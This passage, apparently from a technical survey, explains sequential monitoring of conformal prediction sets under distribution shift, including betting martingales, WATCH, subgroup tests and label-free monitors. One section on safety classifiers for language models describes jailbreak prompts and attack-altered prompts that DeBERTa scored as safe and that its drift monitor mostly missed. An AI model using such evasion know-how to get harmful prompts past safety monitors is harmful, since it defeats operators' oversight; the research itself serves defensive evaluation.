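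*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current rate instead of the running average. Its null hypothesis is that the probability of a miss, given the past, never exceeds the limit. It uses the same betting factor with m set to that limit, so an alarm means the limit was exceeded at some point, though it may no longer be.

This test can also be slow after a long quiet period if the bettor keeps betting throughout. In the example, the best constant bet for the change to 22% multiplies wealth by 1.47 after a miss and by 0.92 after a hit. On average, the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.039 per label before the takeover and grows by 0.017 per label after it, so each label before the takeover cancels the gain from more than two labels after it. Timans and colleagues reduce this loss by betting nothing while their estimate of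 miscoverage is below the limit. They can also base the estimate on a sliding window of recent labels, which reacts faster but is noisier.

The restarts described earlier for conformal test martingales would also work here. With the same starting shares as before, the bettor who starts at the takeover needs about 900 labels to raise an alarm at the 5% level, which takes less than five weeks, compared with 37 weeks for the running average.

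Timans and colleagues tested their method on satellite images of land use. They trained a classifier on 11 years of images and monitored it over the next five. Miscoverage fell slightly in the second year of monitoring and then rose sharply. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, theirs had the shortest detection delays. The plain running average, which has no such guarantee, raised some alarms too early.

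### Testing each group

These tests are all slow to detect a loss of coverage in group B if they pool all the patients. When the new strain cuts coverage in group B from 63% to 33%, overall coverage falls only from 90% to 87%.

To see how much the pooling costs, consider an ideal bettor who knows the old and new miss rates and starts betting at the change. The best bet multiplies wealth by the new probability of each outcome divided by the old one. In group B, a miss multiplies it by 0.67/0.37 = 1.81 and a hit by 0.33/0.63 = 0.52. At the old rates the game is fair, because 0.37 × 1.81 + 0.63 × 0.52 = 1. At the new rates, the logarithm of wealth grows per label by an average of

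0.67 × ln(0.67/0.37) + 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.63) = 0.184,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old rates. A 5% limit on false alarms requires a wealth of 20, so the test needs about ln 20 / 0.184 = 3.00 / 0.184 ≈ 16 labels from group B. Only one patient in ten belongs to the group, so the hospital has to collect about 160 labels in all, which takes less than a week.

For overall coverage, the same calculation gives

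0.13 × ln(0.13/0.10) + 0.87 × ln(0.87/0.90) = 0.0046,

and 3.00 / 0.0046 ≈ 650 labels, or more than three weeks. A label from group B carries about 40 times as much information as one from the pooled record, which more than makes up for the fact that such labels are ten times as rare.

Testing a group separately helps more when the group is smaller. If a group with 1% of the patients had the same loss of coverage, a test on that group alone would need about 1,600 labels from the whole stream, or eight weeks of data. The test on overall coverage would have to detect a fall of 0.3 points, which would take about 60,000 labels, or almost six years.

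#### Correcting for many groups

If a hospital tests 20 groups, the monitor has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. With a Bonferroni correction, each group's bettor has to reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially, this only doubles the delay, from ln 20 / 0.184 to ln 400 / 0.184 labels from group B. The longer delay is about 32 labels from group B, or about 325 from the whole stream. In general, correcting for G groups adds ln G / KL labels from the affected group to the delay.

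Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, prove a similar result for tests that have to learn the best bet. They applied their method to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested each of 29 age and sex groups separately, looking for any whose share of reports was more than twice what its share of vaccinations would predict. With a 10% limit on false alarms, their betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 reports, when the younger boys in that group were just becoming eligible for vaccination. The test was retrospective, so they already knew which side effect to look for.

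#### Groups that nobody named in advance

One could test every group that the recorded attributes define. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, because for each attribute a group can require a yes, require a no or allow either.

| What the hospital tests | Wealth needed for an alarm | Labels from the tested group | Labels from the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 20 | 650 | 650 |
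| Group B alone | 20 | 16 | 160 |
| Group B and 19 others | 400 | 32 | 325 |
| All 59,049 groups, including B | 1.2 million | 76 | 760 |

Testing all 59,049 groups would therefore find the loss in group B almost as soon as testing overall coverage alone would. The greater difficulty is that the ideal test requires the old miss rate in every group. Even with only a few groups, uncertainty about the old rates increases the number of labels needed. Suppose the hospital measures these rates on 1,000 patients, 100 of them from group B, and splits its allowed 5% error equally between the two bounds. The upper bounds on the old miss rates are then about 12% overall and 47% in group B. To show that the new rates of 13% and 67% are above these bounds, even an otherwise ideal test needs about 8,000 labels from the stream for overall coverage and 450 for group B. Most of the 59,049 groups would have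 far too few baseline patients for a useful bound.

With a fixed limit, the monitor needs no baseline and can even learn which patients to bet on, for example by training a classifier on earlier misses. If every patient's chance of a miss is at most the limit, the bets don't favour the bettor, provided that each one is placed before the outcome is known. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) similarly requires subgroup membership to be known at the time of prediction. Its subgroup constraints average miscoverage only over periods when the subgroup is active. But with a limit of 10%, group B's original miss rate of 37% would set off the alarm even without drift, so an alarm can show that a group has poor coverage but not whether its coverage was always poor.

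### Weighted martingales and WATCH

Tests of miscoverage can detect a fall in coverage but don't identify its cause. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH (Weighted Adaptive Testing for Changepoint Hypotheses) to adapt to mild covariate shifts, raise an alarm for other drift and suggest a cause.

WATCH bets on weighted conformal p-values. An ordinary p-value counts every reference score equally, while the weighted version uses the weights of weighted conformal prediction:

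p = Σ w̃ᵢ (1{Sᵢ > S} + U × 1{Sᵢ = S}).

Here S is the new score, the sum runs over the reference scores and the new score, U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the weights w̃ᵢ are proportional to the inputs' density ratios and add up to 1. If the ratios are correct and the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed, the weighted p-value is uniform despite the covariate shift. After the clinic takeover, for example, 22% of ordinary p-values would be 0.1 or less, but the weights calculated earlier would bring this back to 10%.

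WATCH runs two martingales side by side:

1. The main martingale bets on the scores used for the prediction sets. At first, all the weights are equal.
2. The input martingale ignores labels and bets on a score based on the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour among the others.
3. If the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converts its output into density ratios. It updates them with every new case and applies the weights to both the prediction sets and the main martingale.
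4. If the main martingale then reaches its own alarm level, the weights have not explained the change, and WATCH raises an alarm.

The combination of results suggests the cause. The last column lists other explanations that fit the same result.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis in WATCH | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No drift detected | Drift that is too small, too recent or invisible to both scores |
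| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights | An additional concept shift that the main score doesn't show |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | Covariate shift that the input martingale missed |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct | Concept shift alongside covariate shift, label shift, or a poor estimate of the density ratio |

WATCH calls a covariate shift benign if weighting can restore the target coverage with informative sets, which is not what "benign" means in Podkopaev and Ramdas. WATCH has no tolerance for small losses of coverage, and it also treats excessive coverage as harmful because it makes the sets larger than necessary.

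#### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues used data from a US survey of medical spending to simulate a shift towards younger and better-educated people after 500 cases. Coverage of the unweighted intervals rose above the 90% target, and an ordinary conformal test martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage at about 90% and raised no alarm, on average over 200 runs.

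They then simulated concept shifts on three datasets by changing the labels after 100 cases. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm, for WATCH and for the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas with zero tolerance. The tests in the first two columns of results limit the probability of false alarm to 1%, and those in the last two use an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Miscoverage test, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Miscoverage test, run length |
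|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the 1% limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast as the other test. A likely reason is that martingales such as WATCH use whole scores, while the other test uses only hits and misses and must also allow for error in its baseline. WATCH's weights don't explain the difference, since an ordinary martingale had nearly the same delays. With the run-length criterion, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data.

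Different conditions may explain why these results differ from the simulations in which conformal test martingales performed badly. Prinster and colleagues tested a sudden change and gave the martingales thousands of calibration cases from before it. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave theirs at most 100, and some of the changes were gradual.

On photographs with added corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as an ordinary martingale. With the most severe corruption, its average delay was 130 images, compared with 170 for the martingale. The setup favoured WATCH, because Prinster and colleagues mixed some corrupted images into its validation data to help it estimate the weights.

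To test the diagnosis, they simulated a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift on the medical spending data. Both martingales behaved as predicted in the table, but the published curves are averages over 200 runs. A hospital has only one run, and the averages don't show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

An alarm from both martingales is ambiguous because the weights are estimates. In one simulation, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones, so logistic regression estimated the density ratio badly. Coverage rose well above the target, and WATCH raised an alarm. When a neural network estimated the ratio instead, under the same drift, the estimate was good enough and WATCH raised no alarm.

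*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes a direct check for users who have a small labelled sample from deployment. The check uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the distribution of the sample's scores with the weighted distribution of the calibration scores. A large distance shows that the density ratio is wrong or that the distribution of labels given inputs has changed, but not which. A small distance doesn't rule out either problem. For example, if the score is the absolute error, a concept shift that flips the sign of every error leaves the scores unchanged.

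Checking the inputs separately can help narrow down the cause. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) describes a sequential test of whether proposed weights make the old inputs match the new ones closely enough, before anyone uses them. If the weighted inputs match on the features that matter and the main martingale still raises an alarm, concept shift becomes the more likely explanation. The test covers only the features the user chose.

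The diagnosis has no separate category for label shift. In a dengue outbreak, the inputs change because more patients have dengue symptoms, and the probability of dengue given those symptoms also rises. Both martingales may then raise an alarm, which WATCH would classify as extreme covariate shift. New training data from the same kinds of patients would not help if they were collected before the outbreak.

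#### The power of the input test

The diagnosis of concept shift relies on the input martingale raising no alarm, which is weak evidence that the inputs have not changed. The input martingale is an ordinary conformal test martingale, so contamination of its reference set can delay its alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm first, WATCH has not yet started to weight the scores, and a correctable covariate shift looks like a concept shift.

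The choice of input score can decide which martingale reacts first. When the takeover increases group B's share from 10% to 50%, an ideal 5% test of that share needs about six patients, while an ideal test of overall coverage needs about 48. A monitor that tracked group membership would therefore nearly always detect the change in inputs before the change in coverage. A nearest-neighbour distance computed from hundreds of measurements might barely change, because group B patients already have neighbours among the old records.

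#### A missing assumption

The false-alarm guarantee also requires that the weighted p-values be independent. The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed that they were independent for any data distribution, provided that the weights were correct. In the fifth version, Prinster and colleagues report that this claim was false, which they discovered with the help of the language model Claude Opus 5. They add an assumption, called bag sufficiency, that once we know which values have occurred so far, their order gives no further information about the next one.

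Their counterexample has only three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are independent tosses of a fair coin. If they differ, the third always equals the second. If they are equal, the third is another fair toss. The sequences (0, 1) and (1, 0) contain the same values, but their order determines what comes next, which violates bag sufficiency.

Even with exactly correct weights, the second and third p-values are dependent. Each is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor can wait for a second p-value below 0.5 and then bet on the third with the betting function 1.5 − p. This bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − 5/12 = 13/12 on average, a profit of 8.3% in a game that should be fair, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

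Independent observations satisfy bag sufficiency even when their distribution shifts, and the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests assumes independence. The correction therefore doesn't affect the reported experiments, but it matters for streams in which each case resembles the one before, such as repeated readings from one patient.

WATCH's guarantee has another gap, even with independent data. After WATCH begins to adapt, it stops adding new cases to the calibration set and ranks every later score against the same old ones. As with the fixed reference sets described earlier, chance error in that set then affects all the p-values. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee now also requires the calibration scores to match the true distribution exactly. Drawing a new calibration set for every case would make the p-values independent again but would take an enormous amount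 of data. Their survey experiment had about 11,000 calibration cases and only 3,000 test cases, so it was probably too short for the error to matter. A hospital with 500 calibration patients could eventually get an alarm from chance error in the calibration set alone, and WATCH would report it as drift.

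## Monitoring when labels are late or missing

The miscoverage tests in the previous section need the true label of every case they count. A hospital may take weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Inputs are available immediately and in large numbers, so a team can monitor them before the labels arrive, but they may not show whether coverage has fallen.

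### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose the hospital has unlimited labelled records from before a drift and unlimited unlabelled records from after it, so it knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that this can still be too little information to set a useful threshold for each class. The proof constructs two scenarios that the hospital can't tell apart without labels from after the drift.

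The hospital's model gives asthma a low score for patients who wheeze and a high score for patients with chest pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chest-pain patients make up 5% of all patients and that, in both worlds, another 5% wheeze and have asthma.

- In the first world, no patient with chest pain has asthma. The threshold for asthma only has to cover 90% of the asthma patients who wheeze.
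- In the second world, every patient with chest pain has asthma. Half of all asthma patients now have high scores, so the threshold has to be much higher.

A rule that uses no new labels returns the same sets in both worlds. To cover 90% of asthma patients in the second world, it must list asthma for at least 80% of chest-pain patients, even if it covers everyone who wheezes, because 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. All of those entries are useless in the first world. In general, if m is the share of patients in the disputed region and θ is the share of the class that lies there in the second world, the useless entries add at least m(θ − α)/θ labels per patient. Here that is 0.05 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.04 labels per patient, or 0.8 per patient with chest pain.

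If the hospital uses the threshold that suits the first of the two worlds described earlier, coverage for asthma is 90% in that world and 45% in the second, but any monitor that has only the inputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in both.

The impossibility here has a different cause from Vovk's theorem, described earlier, which concerns inputs so rare that the data contain no examples of them. Here the class is common and the records are unlimited, but nothing connects the new records to diagnoses. Valid sets are still possible without labels, since a set containing every diagnosis is always valid. But no label-free rule can be valid under every possible drift without returning needlessly large sets under some drifts.

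### Assumptions that replace labels

An assumption about the drift can rule out one of the two worlds. Under covariate shift, patients with chest pain have asthma as often as they did before, so the old labels are enough to tell which world it is. Under label shift, asthma patients have the same distribution of scores as before, so the old threshold for asthma still works. A user can also assume that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one. This limits how many chest-pain patients could have asthma, and the sets need only allow for the worst case within that limit.

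Unlabelled data can sometimes refute one of these assumptions, but they can't confirm any of them. Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes' inputs in new proportions, so the assumption is false if no such mixture fits. Covariate shift allows any change in the inputs, so the inputs alone can't refute it.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can leave coverage lower than making no correction. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reports coverage for the worst class in simulations of pure label shift. Coverage was about 89% with a separate threshold for each class, computed from the old data, and 88% to 89% with a single unweighted threshold. Weights designed for covariate shift lowered it to between 80% and 87%.

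### The price of a labelled audit

The hospital can avoid these assumptions by labelling a sample of new cases. The audit in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* collects m labelled cases from each class and uses one of their scores as that class's threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage then meets the target in all K classes at once. Ordinary calibration for each class guarantees the target coverage only on average over possible calibration sets.

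The smallest useful audit follows from a short calculation. The highest finite threshold available is the largest of the m scores. It is too low only if all m scores fall below the point that covers a share 1 − α of the class, which has probability (1 − α)^m. The method allows each class an error of δ/(2K) and reserves the other half of δ for keeping thresholds from being too high. A finite threshold therefore requires

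(1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K), or m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

With 60 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 7.78/0.105 = 73.9, so the audit needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. Ordinary calibration needs nine per class, or 540 in total. For the hospital's four diagnoses, the audit needs 49 labels each. If a class has fewer labels than required, its threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes that class.

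A finite threshold can still be far too high. On the 60-class action data with new people, the audit with 79 labels per class, just above the minimum, produced sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

The total number of labels needed to bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value grows in proportion to K log K/ε². The factor K arises because each class needs its own labels, and the logarithm because all K thresholds must be right at once. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, as usual in sampling. The paper proves that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate. Under the audit's rule, keeping coverage between 90% and 95% in all 60 classes would take roughly 1,200 labels per class, or 72,000 in total.

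Rare classes raise the cost further, because the hospital doesn't know a patient's diagnosis before paying to confirm it. If 2% of patients have a certain diagnosis, finding 49 such patients takes about 2,450 confirmed diagnoses, or 12 weeks at 200 a week. In a simulation with 345 classes, the audit needed 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. When the researchers drew that many cases at random and the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of classes still had no finite threshold.

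A small number of new labels can also give worse coverage than a large number of old ones. On the action data, ordinary calibration with 19 new labels per class covered 75.7% of cases in the weakest tenth of classes. Thresholds based on about 334 old labels per class covered 79.3%, because drift caused less error than the noise in so few new labels. It took about 42 new labels per class to match the old thresholds.

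### Audited conformal prediction

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, spend the labels differently. They use some of them to learn where the deployed model fails:

1. Collect labelled cases from the new population and split them into two parts.
2. On one part, train an audit model that estimates, from a patient's record, the probability that the deployed model's top diagnosis is correct.
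3. On the other part, calibrate prediction sets that take this estimate into account.

One version replaces the deployed model's confidence in its top diagnosis with the audit model's estimate, then applies ordinary calibration, which guarantees only marginal coverage. Another groups patients by whether their estimated reliability is above or below cut-offs such as 50% and 90%, and calibrates with the method of Gibbs and colleagues. Coverage is then at least 90% in each group.

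That guarantee applies to the groups that the audit model forms, which may not match the patients for whom the deployed model is truly unreliable. With a 90% target, coverage for those patients can fall short by up to 1.1 times the share of all patients that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the cut-off, divided by the share for whom the deployed model is truly unreliable. If the deployed model is truly unreliable for 10% of patients and the audit model misplaces 2% of all patients, the guarantee for that 10% drops from 90% to 68%.

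The main simulation tested a pure concept shift. The input distribution stayed the same, but in one region covering a tenth of the input space, the labels became random among five classes. Zhou and colleagues gave each method between 200 and 5,000 new labels. Ordinary recalibration restored 90% coverage overall but left the affected cases substantially under-covered. The audited versions covered more of those cases without enlarging the sets for easy ones. Retraining the model also helped, but it produced sets that were too large, especially with few labels. The audited versions had a similar advantage on tumour images when a tenth came from a different hospital.

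The method could therefore respond to a pure concept shift in group B if the audit model can identify the affected patients from their records. With 200 labels, it would have about 20 patients from the group for both training and calibration. It gives no guarantee for group B specifically or for any particular diagnosis. It also isn't a monitor, because someone has to decide when to collect the new labels.

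### A learned error predictor

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, built a monitor that needs no labels after deployment. It adapts the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing true errors with predicted ones:

1. On labelled cases from before deployment, train an error predictor that estimates the size of the main model's error from the input.
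2. On further labelled cases, choose one cut-off that defines a large true error and another above which the monitor flags a predicted error. The cut-offs should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping wrong flags to at most 20% of all flags.
3. During deployment, track the share of cases flagged since the start and subtract the old share of wrong flags.
4. Raise an alarm when a time-uniform lower bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the old share of correct flags.

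Counting flags requires less accuracy from the error predictor than averaging its predictions would, because the predictor only has to rank most of the large errors above the small ones. This matters because its estimates of error size were poor in the experiments.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the average share of wrong flags never rises above its old level. Suppose the monitor used to flag 12% of patients, 10% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it now flags 17%, it counts all five extra points as large errors. But some or all of the extra patients could be unusual ones for whom the model still predicts well, and checking this requires labels. Amoukou and colleagues tested the assumption on labeled data, and it held for about half of the shifts. Most violations were small, often less than one percentage point, and the test's allowance for sampling error would usually cover a violation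 of that size.

In one set of experiments, they removed subgroups from the training data and gradually brought them back during deployment. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they simply put the predicted errors into the original test, that test detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The false-alarm figures are shares of all alarms, so we can infer little from them about the chance of a false alarm when nothing changes. They also trained models to predict income in one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the change, and 2% of its alarms were false.

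The monitor cannot detect a pure concept shift in group B, where the records look the same as before and only the diagnoses associated with them change. The share of flagged patients stays the same, so an alarm is no more likely than it would be without drift, even if coverage in the group falls from 63% to 33%. The assumption about wrong flags can still hold, in which case the false-alarm guarantee does too. The subgroup experiments tested this method on an easier problem, an increase in the share of cases that the model handles badly.

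### Correcting a model's guesses with a few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many provisional ones. At each step, the monitor receives n labelled cases and N unlabelled ones. A labelling model, such as a large language model or even the deployed model itself, supplies a provisional label for every case. The estimated risk, which for prediction sets is the miss rate, is

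η × (provisional risk on the unlabelled cases) + (true risk on the labelled cases) − η × (provisional risk on the labelled cases),

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the provisional labels.

For example, suppose η is 1 and the provisional labels imply a miss rate of 6% among the unlabelled patients and 5% among the labelled patients, whose true miss rate is 15%. The estimate is 6 + 15 − 5 = 16%. The two provisional terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average, however bad the labelling model is. The monitor applies the running-average test to these estimates. The test's limit on false alarms holds without assumptions about the type of drift or the quality of the provisional labels.

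The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current cases. If doctors confirm diagnoses only for the sickest patients, the two provisional terms no longer cancel. Late labels are easier to handle because the hospital can pair them with unlabelled patients from the same week, but the estimate then describes that earlier week.

With the best choice of η, the provisional labels reduce the variance of each estimate by a share ρ²N/(N + n), where ρ is the correlation between true and provisional losses. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance by 46%, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 8%. However, a loss between 0 and 1 becomes an estimate between −η and 1 + η, and the confidence bound has to allow for the wider range. If the labelling model is poor, the monitor can be slower than one that uses only the true labels.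 The researchers limit this problem by choosing η from earlier data.

Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. For an image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor using only the labelled cases, while a label-free monitor raised none before the experiment ended. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The monitor using only labelled cases raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding provisional labels moved the alarm to step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest. In streams without harmful drift, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

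This monitor should never raise an alarm for a pure concept shift that lowers coverage in group B by 30 percentage points. The shift would show up in the true labels, but the monitor tracks average coverage over all patients, which would fall by only 3 points, within the tolerance of 5. The provisional labels may also be least useful for this kind of shift, because a labelling model that learned the old relationship between symptoms and diagnoses will keep predicting the old pattern of misses. Running the monitor on group B alone would avoid averaging over the other patients but leave only a tenth of the labels.

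### Output monitoring for safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a prompt to a language model is harmful. Operators rarely learn in real time whether the prompt was harmful, so Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only these probabilities. It measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 probabilities and a fixed window from the start of the stream. For each classifier, Leong ran 50 streams without drift and set the alarm level so that about 97% of them would have triggered no alarm. That alarm level doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm in a longer stream.

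Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety rules. An alarm eventually went off in all 800 streams. In 694 (87%), the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without drift had none. Among these, the average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one.

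The table shows each classifier's average delays for the easiest and hardest of five kinds of shift. The last three columns give coverage, against a 90% target, when paraphrased harmful requests replaced harmless prompts.

| Classifier | False alarms | Delay (prompts) | Coverage before | Coverage after | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 24 to 37 | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
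| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 25 to 35 | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 28 to 94 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 28 to 86 | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The false-alarm rates may be too low, because the streams used to set the alarm levels overlapped with those used to test them. The rates also depend on the traffic. When Leong gave DeBERTa a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and long conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

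The delays don't show how quickly the monitor would detect a failing classifier. The prompts were harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. Harmful prompts that the classifier scores as safe are more dangerous. Leong tried 22 prompts that an attack had altered until DeBERTa gave them low probabilities of harm. DeBERTa's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the altered prompts produced much the same outputs as harmless ones. Those runs reused the same few prompts, so they don't establish a general miss rate.

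#### Recalibration that fails silently

After an alarm, the system tries to restore coverage with weighted conformal prediction. Like WATCH, it estimates the density ratios with a classifier, here a logistic regression on the safety classifier's internal representation of each prompt. For three of the four safety classifiers, the reweighting had almost no effect. The representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with only a few hundred examples the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example then received the minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign but here resulted from the equal weights.

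Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, to about 89% for both. But Leong did not measure the size of the sets. There are only two labels, so a set that contains both is always correct, and the extra coverage may come from such sets, which don't help classify a prompt. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so no weighting of the calibration scores can show how high the scores of harmful prompts will be.

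This monitor can't detect a pure concept shift either. Suppose an innocent phrase becomes slang for a drug among one group of users, who type it as often as before. The classifier still returns the same probabilities, so the monitor registers no change.

### Choosing which cases to label

If the hospital can't rule out a pure concept shift, it has to keep confirming some diagnoses even while the inputs look stable. Suppose it can confirm 20 a week. An ideal test needs about 16 labels from group B to detect the fall in coverage from 63% to 33%. If the hospital picks patients at random, only two a week come from group B, so the test takes eight weeks. If it picks ten a week from each group, the test takes less than two weeks, but the hospital gets ten labels a week from group A instead of 18.

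Picking patients at random within each group keeps the coverage estimate for that group unbiased. To estimate overall coverage, the hospital must weight the groups by their shares of all patients. An alarm from an input monitor can justify extra labels for the patients whose records have changed, but the regular sample must continue because a pure concept shift would never trigger that alarm. If doctors need six weeks to confirm a diagnosis, the hospital will detect a drop in coverage six weeks later than it would with immediate labels.

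## Dependent data and self-adjusting predictors

An alarm from a conformal test martingale is evidence that the data are not exchangeable, but not necessarily that they have drifted. A series without drift can raise the same alarm if each value resembles the one before it, as daily blood pressure readings do.

Suppose a score is high on half of all days and low on the other half, and each day's score matches the previous day's with probability 0.9. The process never changes. After a long record, high scores get p-values below about 0.5 and low scores get p-values above it. A bettor can therefore predict that the next p-value will fall in the same half as the last one, using a betting function that equals 1.8 on that half and 0.2 on the other. The logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 per day, so wealth reaches 20 in about eight days. The test correctly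 rejects exchangeability, even though the data have not drifted.

Tests of miscoverage don't assume exchangeability, but dependence affects them too. If an interval misses on 5% of calm days and 20% of turbulent ones, and the limit on miscoverage is 10%, it violates the null hypothesis of Timans and colleagues in every turbulent period. This is true even if the pattern of calm and turbulent periods never changes.

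### Forecasts with overlapping labels

Forecasting several steps ahead makes forecast errors dependent even when the noise is independent. If a model issues a 96-hour forecast every hour, successive forecasts share 95 of the 96 hours that determine their errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what this overlap does to a conformal test martingale.

Their score adds up the squared errors over all 96 steps, each divided by its expected variance. If the errors are independent noise, successive scores are moving sums that share most of their terms, and the correlation between two scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96. It is 0.99 for neighbours, 0.75 for scores 24 steps apart, and zero for scores 96 or more steps apart. Such scores can't be exchangeable, because exchangeability requires every pair of scores to have the same joint distribution, and here the first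 and second scores are dependent while the first and ninety-seventh are independent.

To measure the effect on false alarms, Han and colleagues simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps in which nothing changed. They did this once with separate noise for each forecast and once with noise shared between successive forecasts, as it would be in practice. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, or about 3 runs in 60. The ranges come from repeating the test with three sets of random tie-breaks.

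| How the score is computed | Fresh noise for every forecast | Shared noise | Share of tests with an alarm, shared noise, every 96th score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true forecast and variance | 2 to 3 runs | 58 to 59 runs | 0.9% |
| By a model that keeps learning | 1 to 2 runs | 54 to 55 runs | 0.3% |

The last column shows the effect of keeping only every 96th score, so that no two scores share a label. This leaves about 208 scores per run, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the lower alarm rate, because more than 70% of tests on the same number of consecutive scores raised an alarm. When the score uses the true forecast and variance, the spaced scores are independent and the false-alarm guarantee holds again. When the model keeps learning, each score still depends on all earlier labels through the model, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though the observed rate is low.

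Spacing the scores makes detection slower. With hourly forecasts, the monitor gets one usable score every four days, so detecting a change that requires 28 scores would take almost four months.

A model that is still learning can also cause false alarms. In another simulation, the noise was independent and the underlying process did not change, but the model was still estimating the size of the noise when monitoring began. As the estimate settled, the average score rose from about 90 to 96, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. Extending the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps removed every alarm.

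#### Alarms on real records

Han and colleagues then applied the martingale to five public records, two of transformer oil temperature and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three pretrained models made the forecasts, and an adapter, a small model that learns from recent errors, corrected them as labels arrived. The martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs, whereas a 5% limit would allow about nine. The errors of the uncorrected forecasts also triggered an alarm in all 45 runs when the researchers fixed the scale of the score beforehand, so adaptation wasn't necessary for the alarms.

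Keeping only every 96th score reduced the share of tests with an alarm from 63% to 3% when labels arrived immediately, and from 67% to 4% when they arrived 96 steps late. Overlap therefore accounts for much of the problem, but not all. When the score used only the first step of each forecast, which removes the overlap, 54 of 90 runs still raised an alarm.

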